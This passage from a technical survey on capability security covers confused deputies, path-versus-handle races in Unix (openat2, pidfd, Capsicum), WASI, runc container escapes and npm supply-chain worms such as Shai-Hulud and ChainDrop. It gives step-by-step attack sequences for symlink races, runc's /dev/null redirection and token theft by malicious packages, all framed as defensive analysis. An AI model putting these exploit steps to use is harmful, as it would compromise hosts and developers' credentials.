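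Tracking also stops harmless programs. In one example, a program with no attacker in it copies a value from a low-ranking location to a higher-ranking one, and it is authorized to write to both. Both kinds of tracking stop this program, while the capability semantics lets it run. But the capability semantics also stops some harmless programs. If a deputy only ever writes the constant 1, no attacker can influence it, yet the capability semantics stops the program if the attacker's code merely produces a reference to a protected location, whereas tracking lets it finish.

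With full tracking, the programmer of a real compiler would have to endorse every place where a user's input legitimately affects protected data. There may be many such places, and each endorsement is an exception to the guarantee.

### A narrower question with an easier answer

In *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, Spiessens (2007) had earlier asked what a deputy in a capability system must avoid doing so that it never uses its own file as though the client had supplied it. That question is closer to Karp's. Spiessens built a model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a simplified system, and used it on a system with a client, a deputy and a file belonging to each. The client and its file could behave in any way, and the deputy had to be able to use the client's file.

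The tool found a single solution, with seven prohibitions. Four concern where the deputy's own file may go:

- The deputy must not return it as the result of a request.
- The deputy must not send it to the client.
- The deputy must not send it to the client's file, which might be a hostile program that merely looks like a file.
- The deputy must not send it to itself, since it could mistake its own message for a client's request.

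The other three stop the deputy from passing the client, the client's file or itself to its own file, in case that file is an active program. They are unnecessary if that file is plain data.

These rules are far less restrictive than the conditions of Theorem 4. A compiler can follow them and still write its billing file, because Spiessens asked only which file the deputy uses for the client, not whether the client influences what goes into the deputy's own file. But the deputy has to follow the rules itself, since the capability system doesn't do that for it.

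Miller gave a rougher rule in the 2026 thread, that a deputy is safe from the attack if it designates resources only with capabilities. Miller called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't meet, and thought most of them are safe anyway, although this argument can't prove it. William Leslie, another participant, described an unsafe one, which puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose an entry.

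Sealed boxes can cause the same problem. A sealed box contains a capability that only the holder of a matching "unsealer" can take out, so someone can pass a box along without being able to use its contents. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019), another mailing-list discussion, Karp pointed out that Hardy's compiler is vulnerable again if the user, instead of naming the billing file, hands it a box containing the capability to write that file. The compiler can prevent this by accepting only unsealed capabilities for output. Miller agreed that such boxes make confused deputies possible and thought accidental cases unlikely, but admitted he might be underestimating the danger.

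### Proofs that references stay where they belong

All of this assumes that programs can't get references by other means, a guarantee usually called capability safety. Rajani and colleagues define it to mean that a principal can acquire a capability only if it could reach that capability from the ones it started with. They prove in Theorem 3 that the capability semantics has this property, and they credit Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly with a 2010 proof for Cajita, a restricted form of JavaScript.

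*Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) explains that the simple guarantee that the authority a program can reach never grows isn't enough for object capabilities, because their authority depends on the software behind them. Newer proofs therefore define when a value is "safe to share" with untrusted code. In *Cerisier* (2026), code is safe to execute if the machine runs safely when it starts at that code with only safe values in its registers.

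*Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an idealised version of CHERIoT, a processor design with its own small operating system. The processor uses unforgeable capabilities in place of ordinary memory addresses, and the operating system divides software into isolated compartments. A privileged routine called the switcher, about 150 lines of assembly code, handles calls between them. The researchers proved that the switcher meets its specification and checked the proof with Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Because the proof is about machine code, it covers untrusted code written in any language.

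One of their examples has a trusted compartment, K, and two unknown ones, B and C:

1. K sets two variables, b and c, to 0.
2. K calls B and gives it a reference to b. When B returns, K checks that c is still 0.
3. K sets b to 42, calls C and gives it a reference to c. When C returns, K checks that b is still 42.

The proof shows that both checks always succeed, whatever code B and C contain, provided that they can't call each other. If they could, B might pass C its reference to b. Another example shows that K can lend the unknown compartment a reference for a single call. The compartment can't keep a copy for later, partly because the switcher clears the stack, the working memory that calls use.

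However, K never checks the variable it has just shared. B may have put any number in b, and K overwrites it before going on. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, acknowledge a related limit in their capability-safe form of Scala, where an agent's code performs only safe operations but may still produce wrong results.

### Which resource, and what happens to it

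The proofs support using the maxim to control which resources a program can reach and what kind of access each reference allows, but not to control what the program does within that access.

That last qualification matters more in practice than in the 2016 language, where the only way to change a location is to replace its whole value. A real system could give the compiler a reference to a ledger that only adds entries and rejects negative amounts. No user could then trick the compiler into using that reference to erase old bills. This protection would depend on the ledger's code being correct, and it would not stop a user from getting a small bill by making a large program look small.

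## Names and handles in operating systems

Unix has long given programs both names and handles, so there are decades of experience with how each fails. Many of these failures involve programs that identify files by path and have more authority than the people they serve. Linux and FreeBSD have gradually added system calls that take handles instead of paths, usually in response to a particular kind of failure.

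### Checking one file and deleting another

Unix systems have an administrator account, root, which ordinary file permissions do not restrict. They also have symbolic links, files that redirect one path to another. In *Secure Applications Need Flexible Operating Systems* (1997), Mazières and Kaashoek described how an ordinary user could exploit the two together to delete the system's password file.

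Many sites ran a regular clean-up job as root. It used a program called `find` to search the scratch directory `/tmp`, where any user can create files, and ran `rm` to delete the old ones. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker creates a directory called `/tmp/etc` and puts a file called `passwd` in it.
2. `find` checks that `/tmp/etc` is not a symbolic link, lists its contents and finds `passwd`.
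3. The attacker renames the directory to `/tmp/x` and creates a symbolic link called `/tmp/etc` that points to the system directory `/etc`.
4. `find` runs `rm` on the path `/tmp/etc/passwd`. The kernel follows the link and deletes `/etc/passwd`.

The check in step 2 was correct, but its result was out of date by step 4. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The attacker can make the race easier to win by filling `/tmp/etc` with files so that listing it takes a long time.

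A program can check one file and then open another, even if it uses the same path both times, because the kernel looks up the path again on each call. Suppose a print service running as root checks that Alice may read `report.txt`. Alice then replaces the file with a link to one that only root can read. When the service opens `report.txt`, it opens the linked file and prints it.

A handle closes this gap because the system looks up the name only once. The clean-up job could open `/tmp/etc`, refusing symbolic links, and then delete `passwd` from the open directory. If the attacker renames the directory in the meantime, the handle still refers to it, and root deletes only the attacker's own file. The print service could open `report.txt` and then check the permissions of the file it opened.

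### System calls that use every privilege

Mazières and Kaashoek blamed many of these bugs on the ambient authority in Unix system calls. A program running as root can't have the kernel open a file only if Alice has permission to open it, so it has to check her permission first, which brings back the race between the check and the open.

Some programs left the check out. NetBSD's `at` command, which schedules jobs, ran as root and let users specify an input file. Until shortly before the paper, anyone could use it to read any file on the system. The command was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, except that it leaked data instead of damaging it.

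Even careful programmers had to work hard to avoid such problems. The secure login program `ssh` needed root's authority to read one protected file, but it also had to write files in the user's home directory without overwriting anything the user couldn't overwrite. Writing them as root risked a race condition, but if the program gave up root's authority first, the user might attach a debugger to it. Its author eventually split it into three processes that communicated over pipes.

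Mazières and Kaashoek proposed that programs should specify which credentials to use for each system call. The kernel would compare the chosen credential with the file's access control list. A user could also derive a narrower credential and give it to downloaded code to let it write to only one directory. This would provide Property D but not Property A, because the program would still name the file separately from the credential. They also wanted the kernel to check access to file objects instead of paths, which can change. Their position paper relied on known bugs and worked examples, not measurements.

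### Opening files relative to a handle

The `openat` call, added to Linux in version 2.6.16, takes a handle to a directory and a path relative to it. The Linux manual page *openat(2)* explains that with plain `open`, someone could change a directory in the path while the call was in progress. A program can avoid this by opening the directory first and then passing its handle to `openat`. Similar calls create directories, delete files and make links.

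However, the rest of the path is still a name. If it begins with a slash, `openat` ignores the handle. A symbolic link or the component `..`, which means the parent directory, can also lead out of the starting directory. A program could look for these before opening the file, but an attacker could add a link after the check.

Linux 5.6 introduced `openat2`, which can enforce a boundary during the lookup itself. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes two ways to do this. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects any path that leaves the starting directory, while `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats that directory as the root of the whole file system. If a program has a handle to `/box`, the calls behave as follows:

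| Path supplied | `openat` | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/etc/hosts` | opens `/etc/hosts` | error | opens `/box/etc/hosts` |
| `../etc/hosts` | opens `/etc/hosts` | error | opens `/box/etc/hosts` |
| `link/hosts`, where `link` points to `/etc` | opens `/etc/hosts` | error | opens `/box/etc/hosts` |

Corbet (2019) explained in *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* that the developers didn't add these options to `openat` because that call ignores options it doesn't recognise. On an older kernel, a program could request a boundary, not get one, and have no way to detect that it was missing.

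Enforcing the boundary is difficult even inside the kernel. An attacker can move a directory while a lookup is passing through it, so that `..` leads somewhere unexpected. If `openat2` can't rule out an escape, it returns an error and the program may try again. FreeBSD's earlier version of the same restriction had a bug that made it "effectively insecure", according to the Linux manual, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it.

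### Process numbers that change owner

Processes have a similar problem because Unix identifies them by number and reuses the numbers. Most Linux systems in 2019 had about 32,000 process numbers. If a program's helper is process 4,000 and exits, another process can get that number and receive a stop signal meant for the helper. Corbet (2019), in *Rethinking race-free process signaling*, reported that this had caused real vulnerabilities.

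Linux 5.1 added a system call that sends a signal through a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to a process. The pidfd never refers to a different process, even if the kernel reuses the original process's ID number, so the signal either reaches the right process or fails.

A program can get a pidfd by passing a process number to `pidfd_open`, but by then the number may already belong to a different process. The kernel developers agreed that the only fully race-free way was for the kernel to return the pidfd when it creates the process. Corbet expected them to drop `pidfd_open` for this reason, but the Linux manual page *pidfd_send_signal* still lists it alongside the safer method.

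A pidfd reliably designates a process, but the authority to signal that process still depends on the caller's identity. The same manual page lists an error for callers who lack permission to signal the target, so a pidfd is not a full capability.

### Capsicum

All these calls are optional, and a program that uses them can still call plain `open`. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a stronger restriction, an addition to FreeBSD that stops a program from using global names.

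A process calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode. It can't leave this mode, and neither can any process it starts. The kernel then blocks the process from using global namespaces, including those for file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The process can still use the descriptors it already has and any that other processes send it. It can also open files beneath a directory if it has a descriptor for that directory.

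An ordinary file descriptor is too powerful for this purpose because even a read-only one lets a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum can therefore wrap a descriptor in a list of allowed operations, chosen from about 60 rights. A program can make a new wrapper with fewer rights but not with more.

Watson and colleagues also banned `..` in paths looked up from a wrapped directory handle. They had considered blocking it only at the top of the directory, but two cooperating sandboxes could keep rearranging the directories so that the check always passed. The ban reduced flexibility somewhat, but they preferred it to cleverer rules that might have had flaws.

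They converted four programs:

| Program | Lines changed or added | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic | 2 to enter capability mode, about 10 with tighter descriptors | Looking up internet names stopped working until they switched to a different resolver |
| `dhclient`, which obtains a network address | 2 | The sandbox could still change the address database and send arbitrary log messages |
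| `gzip`, which compresses files | 409, about 16% of its source | The chosen compression level did not reach the sandbox at first |
| Chromium, a web browser | about 100 | None reported, but the browser was already split into separate processes |

The `gzip` conversion at first used the wrong compression setting, which made the program appear faster. The setting was wrong because the sandboxed code no longer shared a variable with the rest of the program, an error the compiler didn't catch.

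The measured overhead was small. Operations on a wrapped descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer, an increase of around 10% for a call that only reports a file's details and 4% for reading 10,000 bytes. Watson and colleagues couldn't measure any slowdown in `tcpdump` or `dhclient`. Starting `gzip` in a sandbox took an extra 2.4 milliseconds regardless of file size, and once files reached about 512 kilobytes, the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions ran within 5% of each other.

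Capsicum's designers also compared how much code it took to sandbox Chromium on different systems. The Windows version took 22,350 lines, one of the Linux versions took 200, and the Capsicum version took 100. These counts give some indication of how well each system's tools suited the job, but they don't measure security, and the designers did the Capsicum conversion themselves.

The choice of programs probably made conversion look easier than it usually is. `tcpdump` opens everything it needs at the start and then processes packets in a loop, which is ideal for capability mode. Chromium's developers had already done most of the work of separating its parts. The results show that some important programs can give up global names with little effort, but not how much effort a typical program would take. Watson and colleagues considered programming difficulty the largest remaining problem.

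### Directories opened in advance

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) lets them use files and other outside resources. Before a program starts, the host opens the directories the program should have access to and passes it their handles. The program has no access to global file paths and can open files only relative to these preopened directories.

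Most existing code still calls `open` with a path, so WASI's C library compares the path with the names of the preopened directories, picks the matching handle, and opens the rest of the path relative to it. This makes old programs easier to port to WASI, but it recreates the problem of Hardy's compiler inside the program, because a path the user supplies can select a directory the operator supplied.

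Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly, also marks ambient authority in its programming interface. Some functions require an extra argument of type `AmbientAuthority`, which a developer gets by calling `ambient_authority`. The call takes no arguments, so it doesn't stop anyone from using ambient authority, but a reviewer can search the code for it.

A preopened directory confines a program only if the host's code is correct. On Windows, names such as `COM1` act as global names for hardware devices, whatever directory they appear in. Wasmtime blocked these names but missed variants written with superscript digits, such as `COM¹`. A program with access to any directory could therefore reach devices outside it. Wasmtime's maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-51745, in 2024.

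### The runc container escapes

A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the machine, including its own file tree. Docker, Kubernetes and other container systems use a program called runc to start containers. runc usually has root's authority over the host and must work inside a file tree that may come from a stranger. In the talk *Path Safety in the Trenches*, Sarai (2025), a runc maintainer, observed that the most effective attacks on such programs were generally attacks through the file system, often in a "confused-deputy style".

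In November 2025 Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three vulnerabilities that let a malicious container take over its host. They all involved `/proc`, a directory where Linux presents processes and kernel settings as files. runc protects some of these files by covering them with `/dev/null`, a harmless device that discards whatever a program writes to it. The first attack exploited this step:

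1. The attacker arranges for the container's `/dev` to be in a directory that another process can change.
2. As runc prepares to cover a sensitive file, that process replaces `/dev/null` with a symbolic link to `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern`.
3. runc asks for `/dev/null` by path. The kernel follows the link, and runc makes `core_pattern` available to the container with write access.
4. The attacker writes a command into it. `core_pattern` tells the kernel what to run when a program crashes, and the kernel runs it with full authority over the host.

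The second vulnerability let an attacker use the same trick on the path of the container's terminal. The third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. When runc wrote a security label to a file under `/proc`, the attacker could make the path lead to a different file there, so that the label had no effect or the write crashed the host. Since an earlier attack, runc had checked that the target was a real `/proc` file, but not that it was the right one.

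The attacks required a container with unusual mount settings, which a malicious build file could also supply. They generally failed if the container's root user had no root authority on the host. Sarai called the flaws "very easy-to-make", and two other container programs, crun and youki, had similar ones.

The fix took more than 20 patches. In *Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026), a later version of the talk, the maintainer described the code that creates mount points as now "(mostly) file-descriptor-based". runc opens the container's file tree once and looks up paths relative to that handle, using `openat2` where the kernel supports it. It writes to `/proc` through a handle it has verified. It also checks device numbers to confirm that the file called `/dev/null` is the null device.

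The change sometimes made runc fail on busy systems, because harmless activity could cause `openat2` to return its possible-escape error and runc gave up after 32 tries. Sarai's worst-case test, which constantly renamed files on all 16 cores of a laptop, failed about 3% of the time. Allowing more retries fixed this, and over 50,000 further test runs had no failures.

Another problem involved AppArmor, a Linux security module whose rules identify files by path. runc had started opening a private copy of `/proc` that was not attached to the file tree. AppArmor therefore treated a path such as `/proc/sys/net` as `/sys/net`, applied the rules for the wrong directory, and blocked access.

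### A path the fix missed

In January 2026, Sarai's talk still listed a deeper audit of runc's path-based code as work to do. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6* describes another flaw, which an unreleased Anthropic model found that April. When runc set up a container's `/dev` directory, the first steps used a handle to the container's file tree, but the next ones built a path by joining strings.

If a container image made `/dev` a symbolic link to a directory on the host, the steps in runc that used the handle stayed inside the container, but the steps that used path strings followed the link out. As a result, runc created several links in the host's directory and could delete a file called `ptmx` there. This didn't require a race, because the link was in the image from the start.

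The fix changed what the function receives:

```
before: func setupDevSymlinks(rootfs string) error
after:  func setupDevSymlinks(rootFd *os.File) error
```

The old version received the path to the container's file tree, and the new one receives an open handle to it. runc's maintainers released the patch in June, and Anthropic published the details in August.

The damage was more limited than in 2025, because the attacker could choose the directory but not the names or contents of the links. Anthropic's model and an outside security firm rated the flaw high, but the maintainers rated it medium. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41579*, the attack did not work under Docker, which puts a protective layer over `/dev`, but Podman and containerd had no such layer.

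This case isolates the effect of handles unusually well because the same program processed the same malicious image with the same authority, and only the steps that used path strings escaped. However, it is a single case, and it was discovered because something had failed.

### Counting the failures

Common Weakness Enumeration's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* lists 1,403 recorded vulnerabilities of this type, not all of which involve files. One from September 2026 concerns ContextForge, a gateway for AI tools, where a race in looking up internet names let requests get past a security check.

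A narrower list comes from libpathrs, a library that Sarai wrote to make handle-based lookups easier. libpathrs' *avoidable vulnerabilities* has 19 entries, from 2014 to 2026, for ordinary path flaws that its developers think the library would have prevented. Four have 2026 identifiers. The developers have an interest in showing that the library is useful, and they were not looking for flaws that it would have caused or failed to stop.

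The lists show that the same mistake keeps recurring, even in programs whose maintainers know about it. The runc maintainers, for example, had publicly discussed the third 2025 attack as a possibility before anyone reported it. Neither list can give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the programs that use paths without trouble. Container software also attracts a lot of security research, so its flaws are more likely to be found.

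### Problems with handles

Handles can end up in the wrong process. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that runc had accidentally left open a descriptor to a directory on the host, which let an attacker escape the container completely without forging anything or exploiting a race condition (CVE-2024-21626). Developers have to remember to close any descriptor that a new program shouldn't inherit.

Linux lets a program mark a descriptor so that it closes automatically when a new program starts. But if the program opens the file in one call and sets the mark in another, a second thread might start a new program between the two calls, and that new program would inherit the open descriptor. The Linux man-pages therefore recommend setting the mark in the same call that opens the file.

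Handle-based libraries can have races too. Go's `os.Root` is meant to keep file operations inside one directory. Docker Scout describes a flaw in the `os.Root` function for changing permissions. The function checked for symbolic links to files outside the directory, then made a system call with a flag set to prevent Linux from following links, but the call ignored the flag. An attacker who swapped in a link after the check could therefore make the function change permissions outside the directory.

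Some program also has to open the first handle by name. Sarai's examples of safe code begin by opening `/rootfs` or `/proc` by path. This is reasonable if the attacker can't yet change what those paths refer to, but the program has to be sure of that. For `/proc`, Sarai's code either checks that it has opened the real one or gets a private copy from the kernel.

Finally, a handle to a directory may grant too much authority. `openat2` can keep a program inside a directory, but it doesn't check whether the program opens the intended file there. This restriction was enough for runc, because a malicious container gains little by damaging its own files. But if a service kept two customers' records in the same directory and let each customer supply a file name, one customer could name the other's file, and `openat2` would allow it.

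## Measurements of third-party code in packages and plug-ins

Capsicum and WASI limit what a whole process can do, but a single process usually contains code from many people, and the operating system does not distinguish between them. Most developers build applications out of packages, libraries that other people publish for reuse. The largest collection is npm, for JavaScript. Outside web browsers, JavaScript programs mostly run on Node.js, which lets them use files, the network and other programs.

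### What imported code receives

When an application imports a package, Node.js loads the package's code into the application's own process. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, point out that JavaScript has no privilege separation between packages, unlike Java, whose Security Manager could restrict code inside a process. Each package therefore gets everything the application has:

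- It shares the application's memory and can change built-in objects that all the other code relies on, such as the function that sorts lists.
- It can import the built-in modules for files, network connections and starting programs, just by giving their names.
- It can read the process's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens.

An npm package can also run code before anyone imports it, through install scripts that traditionally ran automatically with the user's full privileges. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a finding that only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts. But one script can run on the machine of everyone whose software depends on that package, including anyone whose coding agent installed it by name.

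Editor plug-ins have much the same access. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, runs its extensions in a separate process but under the user's account, so an extension that counts words can open any file the user can. Browser extensions are more restricted, because each one must declare permissions that the browser enforces. These permissions can still be very broad, and an extension with permission to read every website can read the user's bank statements.

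### A date formatter that reads a credential file

Suppose Alice writes a program called `report.js`, which uses a package called `nice-date` to turn dates into readable text. Alice also publishes packages of her own. npm keeps her publishing token, a secret string that proves she may publish, in a file called `.npmrc` in her home directory. An attacker takes over `nice-date` and releases a new version, which works like this:

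1. Alice runs `node report.js`, and the kernel starts a process under her user ID.
2. `report.js` calls `require('nice-date')`. Node.js finds the package and runs its code in the same process.
3. The package calls `require('fs')`, and Node.js returns the built-in module for files, as it would for any other code.
4. The package builds the path to `.npmrc` and asks to read it.
5. The kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's owner. Both are Alice, so it opens the file.
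6. The package imports a network module in the same way and sends the token to the attacker.
7. The package returns a working date formatter, and `report.js` prints the date.

`report.js` passed the package only a date. The package chose the file by name, and its authority to read that file came from Alice's identity. Because the package is malicious, this attack is closer to a tampered `cp` than to a confused deputy.

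Something very similar happened in 2018 to `eslint-scope`, part of a widely used tool for checking JavaScript. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a malicious update read people's npm credentials and leaked them. The update affected around 4,500 accounts.

### How many strangers one install trusts

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how many people can do this. They used npm's records to build a graph of every package and its dependencies, the other packages it needs. By April 2018 the graph had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, the accounts that can publish new versions. For each package, they counted everything it depended on, directly or through other packages.

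Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Developers saw only a small part of this, because the average package directly named only 2.8 dependencies.

They also counted how many packages a single maintainer or package could affect. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and a group of 20 could together reach more than half of npm. `event-stream`, a package that an attacker used to steal bitcoin, reached 5,466 others, and another 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

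These are counts of who could cause harm, not estimates of how likely harm is. Developers who lock their dependencies to particular versions don't receive a malicious update until they change the lock. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on an average of about 20 maintainers each, but 643 of them relied on more than 100. The data are eight years old, although the 2026 study of package detectors still cites the figure of 79.

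### How much access packages need

Ferreira and colleagues studied how many packages need their authority. They analysed the 604,159 packages that contained valid JavaScript in a February 2018 copy of npm. They searched the code for imports of the built-in modules for files, networking and processes. They also looked for features that could defeat any restriction, such as `eval`, which runs text as code, and changes to built-in objects. A package that used one of these features needed the "all" permission. Every package also needed whatever permissions its dependencies needed.

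| Access needed | All packages | 100 most downloaded | 100 most depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.9% | 27% | 15% |
| Some of files, network and processes | 9.4% | 13% | 15% |
| All | 58.7% | 60% | 70% |

Only 21.9% of packages needed the "all" permission because of their own code, while another 36.8% inherited the need from a dependency. The analysis seems to have overestimated the need. Researchers checked 30 packages by hand and found that 7 had been given "all" unnecessarily.

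They then modified Node.js to enforce these permissions. Each package gets its own version of `require`, which cannot import anything that needs more permissions than the package has. The modified Node.js also rewrites each package's code while loading it, adding checks wherever the code might reach a forbidden feature. Under this system, `nice-date` would fail at step 3.

To test it, they replayed the attacks on `eslint-scope`, `event-stream` and `electron-native-notify`. None of these packages had needed any permissions before the attack, so the malicious versions got none, and all three attacks failed. Twenty command-line applications ran without changes and were 0.2% slower on average. An alternative design puts a membrane around each package and checks every call that crosses it. In earlier studies this slowed programs by about 20%, and when Ferreira and colleagues tried it, they had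 to adapt many existing packages.

Their policy includes some explicit authority. A package with no permissions can still use an open file that its caller passes in, much as `cat` does. But a package with the filesystem permission can open any file the process can, so its authority over files is still ambient.

The benefit also depends on what people install. Over one year, 52% of updates to the 100 most depended-on packages and their dependencies were for packages that needed no permissions. For the 20 applications, only 6% of updates were for such packages, and 86% were for packages with the "all" permission. A typical application would therefore get much less protection than the headline figure of 31.9% suggests.

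Google has taken similar measurements for the Go language. Google (2023) released Capslock, a tool that traces which functions can call which others and reports every route from a package to a privileged operation in Go's standard library. Its "capabilities" are categories of operation, such as "network" or "files", not unforgeable references. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* lists a version for Java and an experimental one for Rust.

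McClintock and Dethridge reported in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages add a new category of access. Ferreira and colleagues found that 0.5% of the updates in their library sample needed more permissions. The two studies define access differently, but both suggest that such updates are rare enough for a person to review each one.

McClintock and Dethridge also found that 9% of Go packages depend indirectly on `os/exec`, which starts other programs. Like capability designers, they recommend writing ordinary libraries that need few privileges themselves and let callers pass in objects that provide the access.

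### The self-spreading npm attacks

In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud, a program that spreads by copying itself, began moving through npm. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) dates the worm's disclosure to September 15. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages.

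On a developer's machine, the worm looked for npm tokens and listed the packages the developer could publish. It then added an install script containing itself to each package and published new versions. A second wave followed in November. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New 'Shai-Hulud' Supply Chain Attack* reported that this variant erased the victim's home directory if it couldn't spread further. CyberScoop gave a lower count of almost 500 packages and reported that the attack had exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under a day.

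Microsoft published a detailed analysis of ChainDrop, a variant from August 2026, which makes it possible to see exactly which authority the worm used. It ran from an install script and collected credentials in several ways:

- It searched the disk for credential files, cloud settings, command histories and the keys that people use to log in to other machines.
- It copied the value of every environment variable.
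- It ran GitHub's command-line tool and asked it for the user's token.
- On automated build machines, it searched the memory of the program running the build.

The worm ran with the user's permissions, so it could read the files and variables without exploiting a flaw in the operating system. It then used the stolen credentials to log in to npm, GitHub, Amazon's cloud and other services, where it looked for more secrets.

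The npm token made the damage much worse because one token could cover every package its owner published. A program has to present a token, so using one isn't ambient in the way that opening `.npmrc` is. But the worm got the token through ambient authority, and the token gave far more access than any one release required. A token limited to one package would still have let the worm poison that package, but not the owner's others.

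Microsoft counted more than 400 packages affected by ChainDrop, while CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* cites the security company Aikido's count of at least 868. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the affected packages had a combined two billion installs a month. This figure measures the packages' normal popularity, not the number of machines the worm infected.

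### What changed during 2026

Attackers began to exploit the systems that publish packages. Many projects build and release their software with automated workflows on GitHub's servers. npm can accept a release because it comes from a particular workflow, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived token. This removes one secret that a worm could steal, but malicious code that gets into the workflow can publish with the workflow's authority.

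On May 11, attackers did this to TanStack, a family of web development packages. Akamai explains that they hijacked its release workflow by planting malicious data in a cache the workflow used. Unit 42, a security research group, counted 84 malicious files that appeared across 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and 169 affected npm packages by the end of the day. The worm's source code became public the next day, and copycat attacks followed.

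In July, an attacker compromised AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) traced the attack to a workflow that built previews of the project's documentation. The workflow ran a stranger's proposed change with the project's own privileges. The attacker later submitted code as the project's bot account, although it isn't clear from the logs how they got its credential. AsyncAPI's normal release process then published five malicious versions. Someone had demonstrated the weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still under review.

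The poisoned versions even had valid provenance, a signed record of which code and workflow produced a package. The record was accurate, but users couldn't learn from it that the maintainers had never approved the code.

The AsyncAPI malware also ran when a program imported the package, not when someone installed it, so npm's new restriction on install scripts did not cover it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless a project explicitly allowed them. Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026) gives the release date of npm v12 as July 8, six days before the AsyncAPI attack.

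ChainDrop still relied on install scripts in August, presumably because many machines had older versions of npm. In September, the package `indexed-btree` avoided install scripts by hiding its loader in code that ran during normal use, as reported in The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The new default blocks the easiest way to run malicious code, but it doesn't reduce what the code can do once a program imports it.

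ChainDrop could also come back through other people's projects. It used stolen GitHub credentials to add settings files for Visual Studio Code and Claude to them. When a developer later used either tool on one of these projects, the settings could start the worm again, even if the developer had never installed the infected package.

### How finely the remedies divide authority

The remedies differ mainly in what they treat as a separate holder of authority. The table shows what each would do about `nice-date`, assuming nobody has deliberately given it access to files.

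| Remedy | What holds the authority | Effect on `nice-date` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm 12's default | Not applicable, since it only controls install scripts | None, because the package runs on import |
| Deno and Node.js permissions | The whole process | Blocks the read unless `report.js` may read that file |
| Ferreira and colleagues' permissions | Each package, in four broad categories | Blocks the import of `fs` |
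| LavaMoat | Each package, by module and global object | Blocks the import of `fs` |
| Pony's tokens | Any code that has received a token | Leaves the package unable to open a file |
| Rust's `AmbientAuthority` | Not applicable, since it only marks code for reviewers | None if the package uses Rust's standard library |

Deno is an alternative to Node.js that by default gives programs no access to files, the network or environment variables. The person running the program grants access on the command line:

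`deno run --allow-read=./data report.js`

This lets `report.js` read the `data` directory but not Alice's `.npmrc`. Node.js has a similar system, but users have to switch it on. Its developers intend it to prevent accidents in trusted code, not to contain malicious code. In both systems, the packages in a process normally share its permissions. If `report.js` has to read a database password, `nice-date` can read it too. Permission to start other programs is especially risky, because those programs may run without the same limits.

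Hardened JavaScript divides authority inside the process. It freezes the built-in objects so that one package can't alter them for the others, and it runs code in compartments. Each compartment has its own global objects, containing only what the application has put there. LavaMoat uses Hardened JavaScript to run each package in its own compartment, with a policy file that lists the modules and globals each package may use. A tool generates the policy by analysing the code, and developers can then review it. If a package is already malicious when the tool analyses it, the policy may allow the access that the malware needs.

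Freezing the built-in objects breaks packages that change them. In the npm study, the analysis assigned the "all" permission to 21.9% of packages because of their own code. About 5% of these packages used `eval`, and the researchers attributed the rest to changes to built-in objects. This is a rough guide to how many packages freezing could break, and the true number is probably lower because the analysis often assigned the "all" permission unnecessarily.

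Pony, a programming language designed for concurrent programs, makes authority visible in a function's signature, the line that lists its inputs and output. When a Pony program starts, its main component receives a root token that represents everything the process may do. It can use this to create narrower tokens, such as one for files, and pass them to other code. A date formatter might have either of these signatures:

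```
fun format(date: PosixDate): String
fun format(date: PosixDate, auth: FileAuth): String
```

A date formatter that doesn't request a token for file access can't open a file unless it gets one some other way. If it requires one, a reviewer should wonder why a date formatter needs access to files. The protection is weaker if a developer passes the root token to every library for convenience, or if a package calls C code, which can bypass the tokens.

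The `AmbientAuthority` type in Wasmtime's Rust code also appears in function signatures. But Rust's standard library doesn't require it, so a malicious package can bypass it.

### Packages that need the access they abuse

Static measurements show what a package's code could do, but not whether there is a good reason for it. gRPC, for example, is a widely used library that lets programs on different machines call each other. For a 2023 version, deps.dev lists 250 direct and 887 indirect results for network access, as well as results for reading files and starting programs. It lists another 1,780 indirect results as "unanalyzed". A malicious update that used the network for another purpose wouldn't add a new category, so it wouldn't be among the 2% of updates that stand out.

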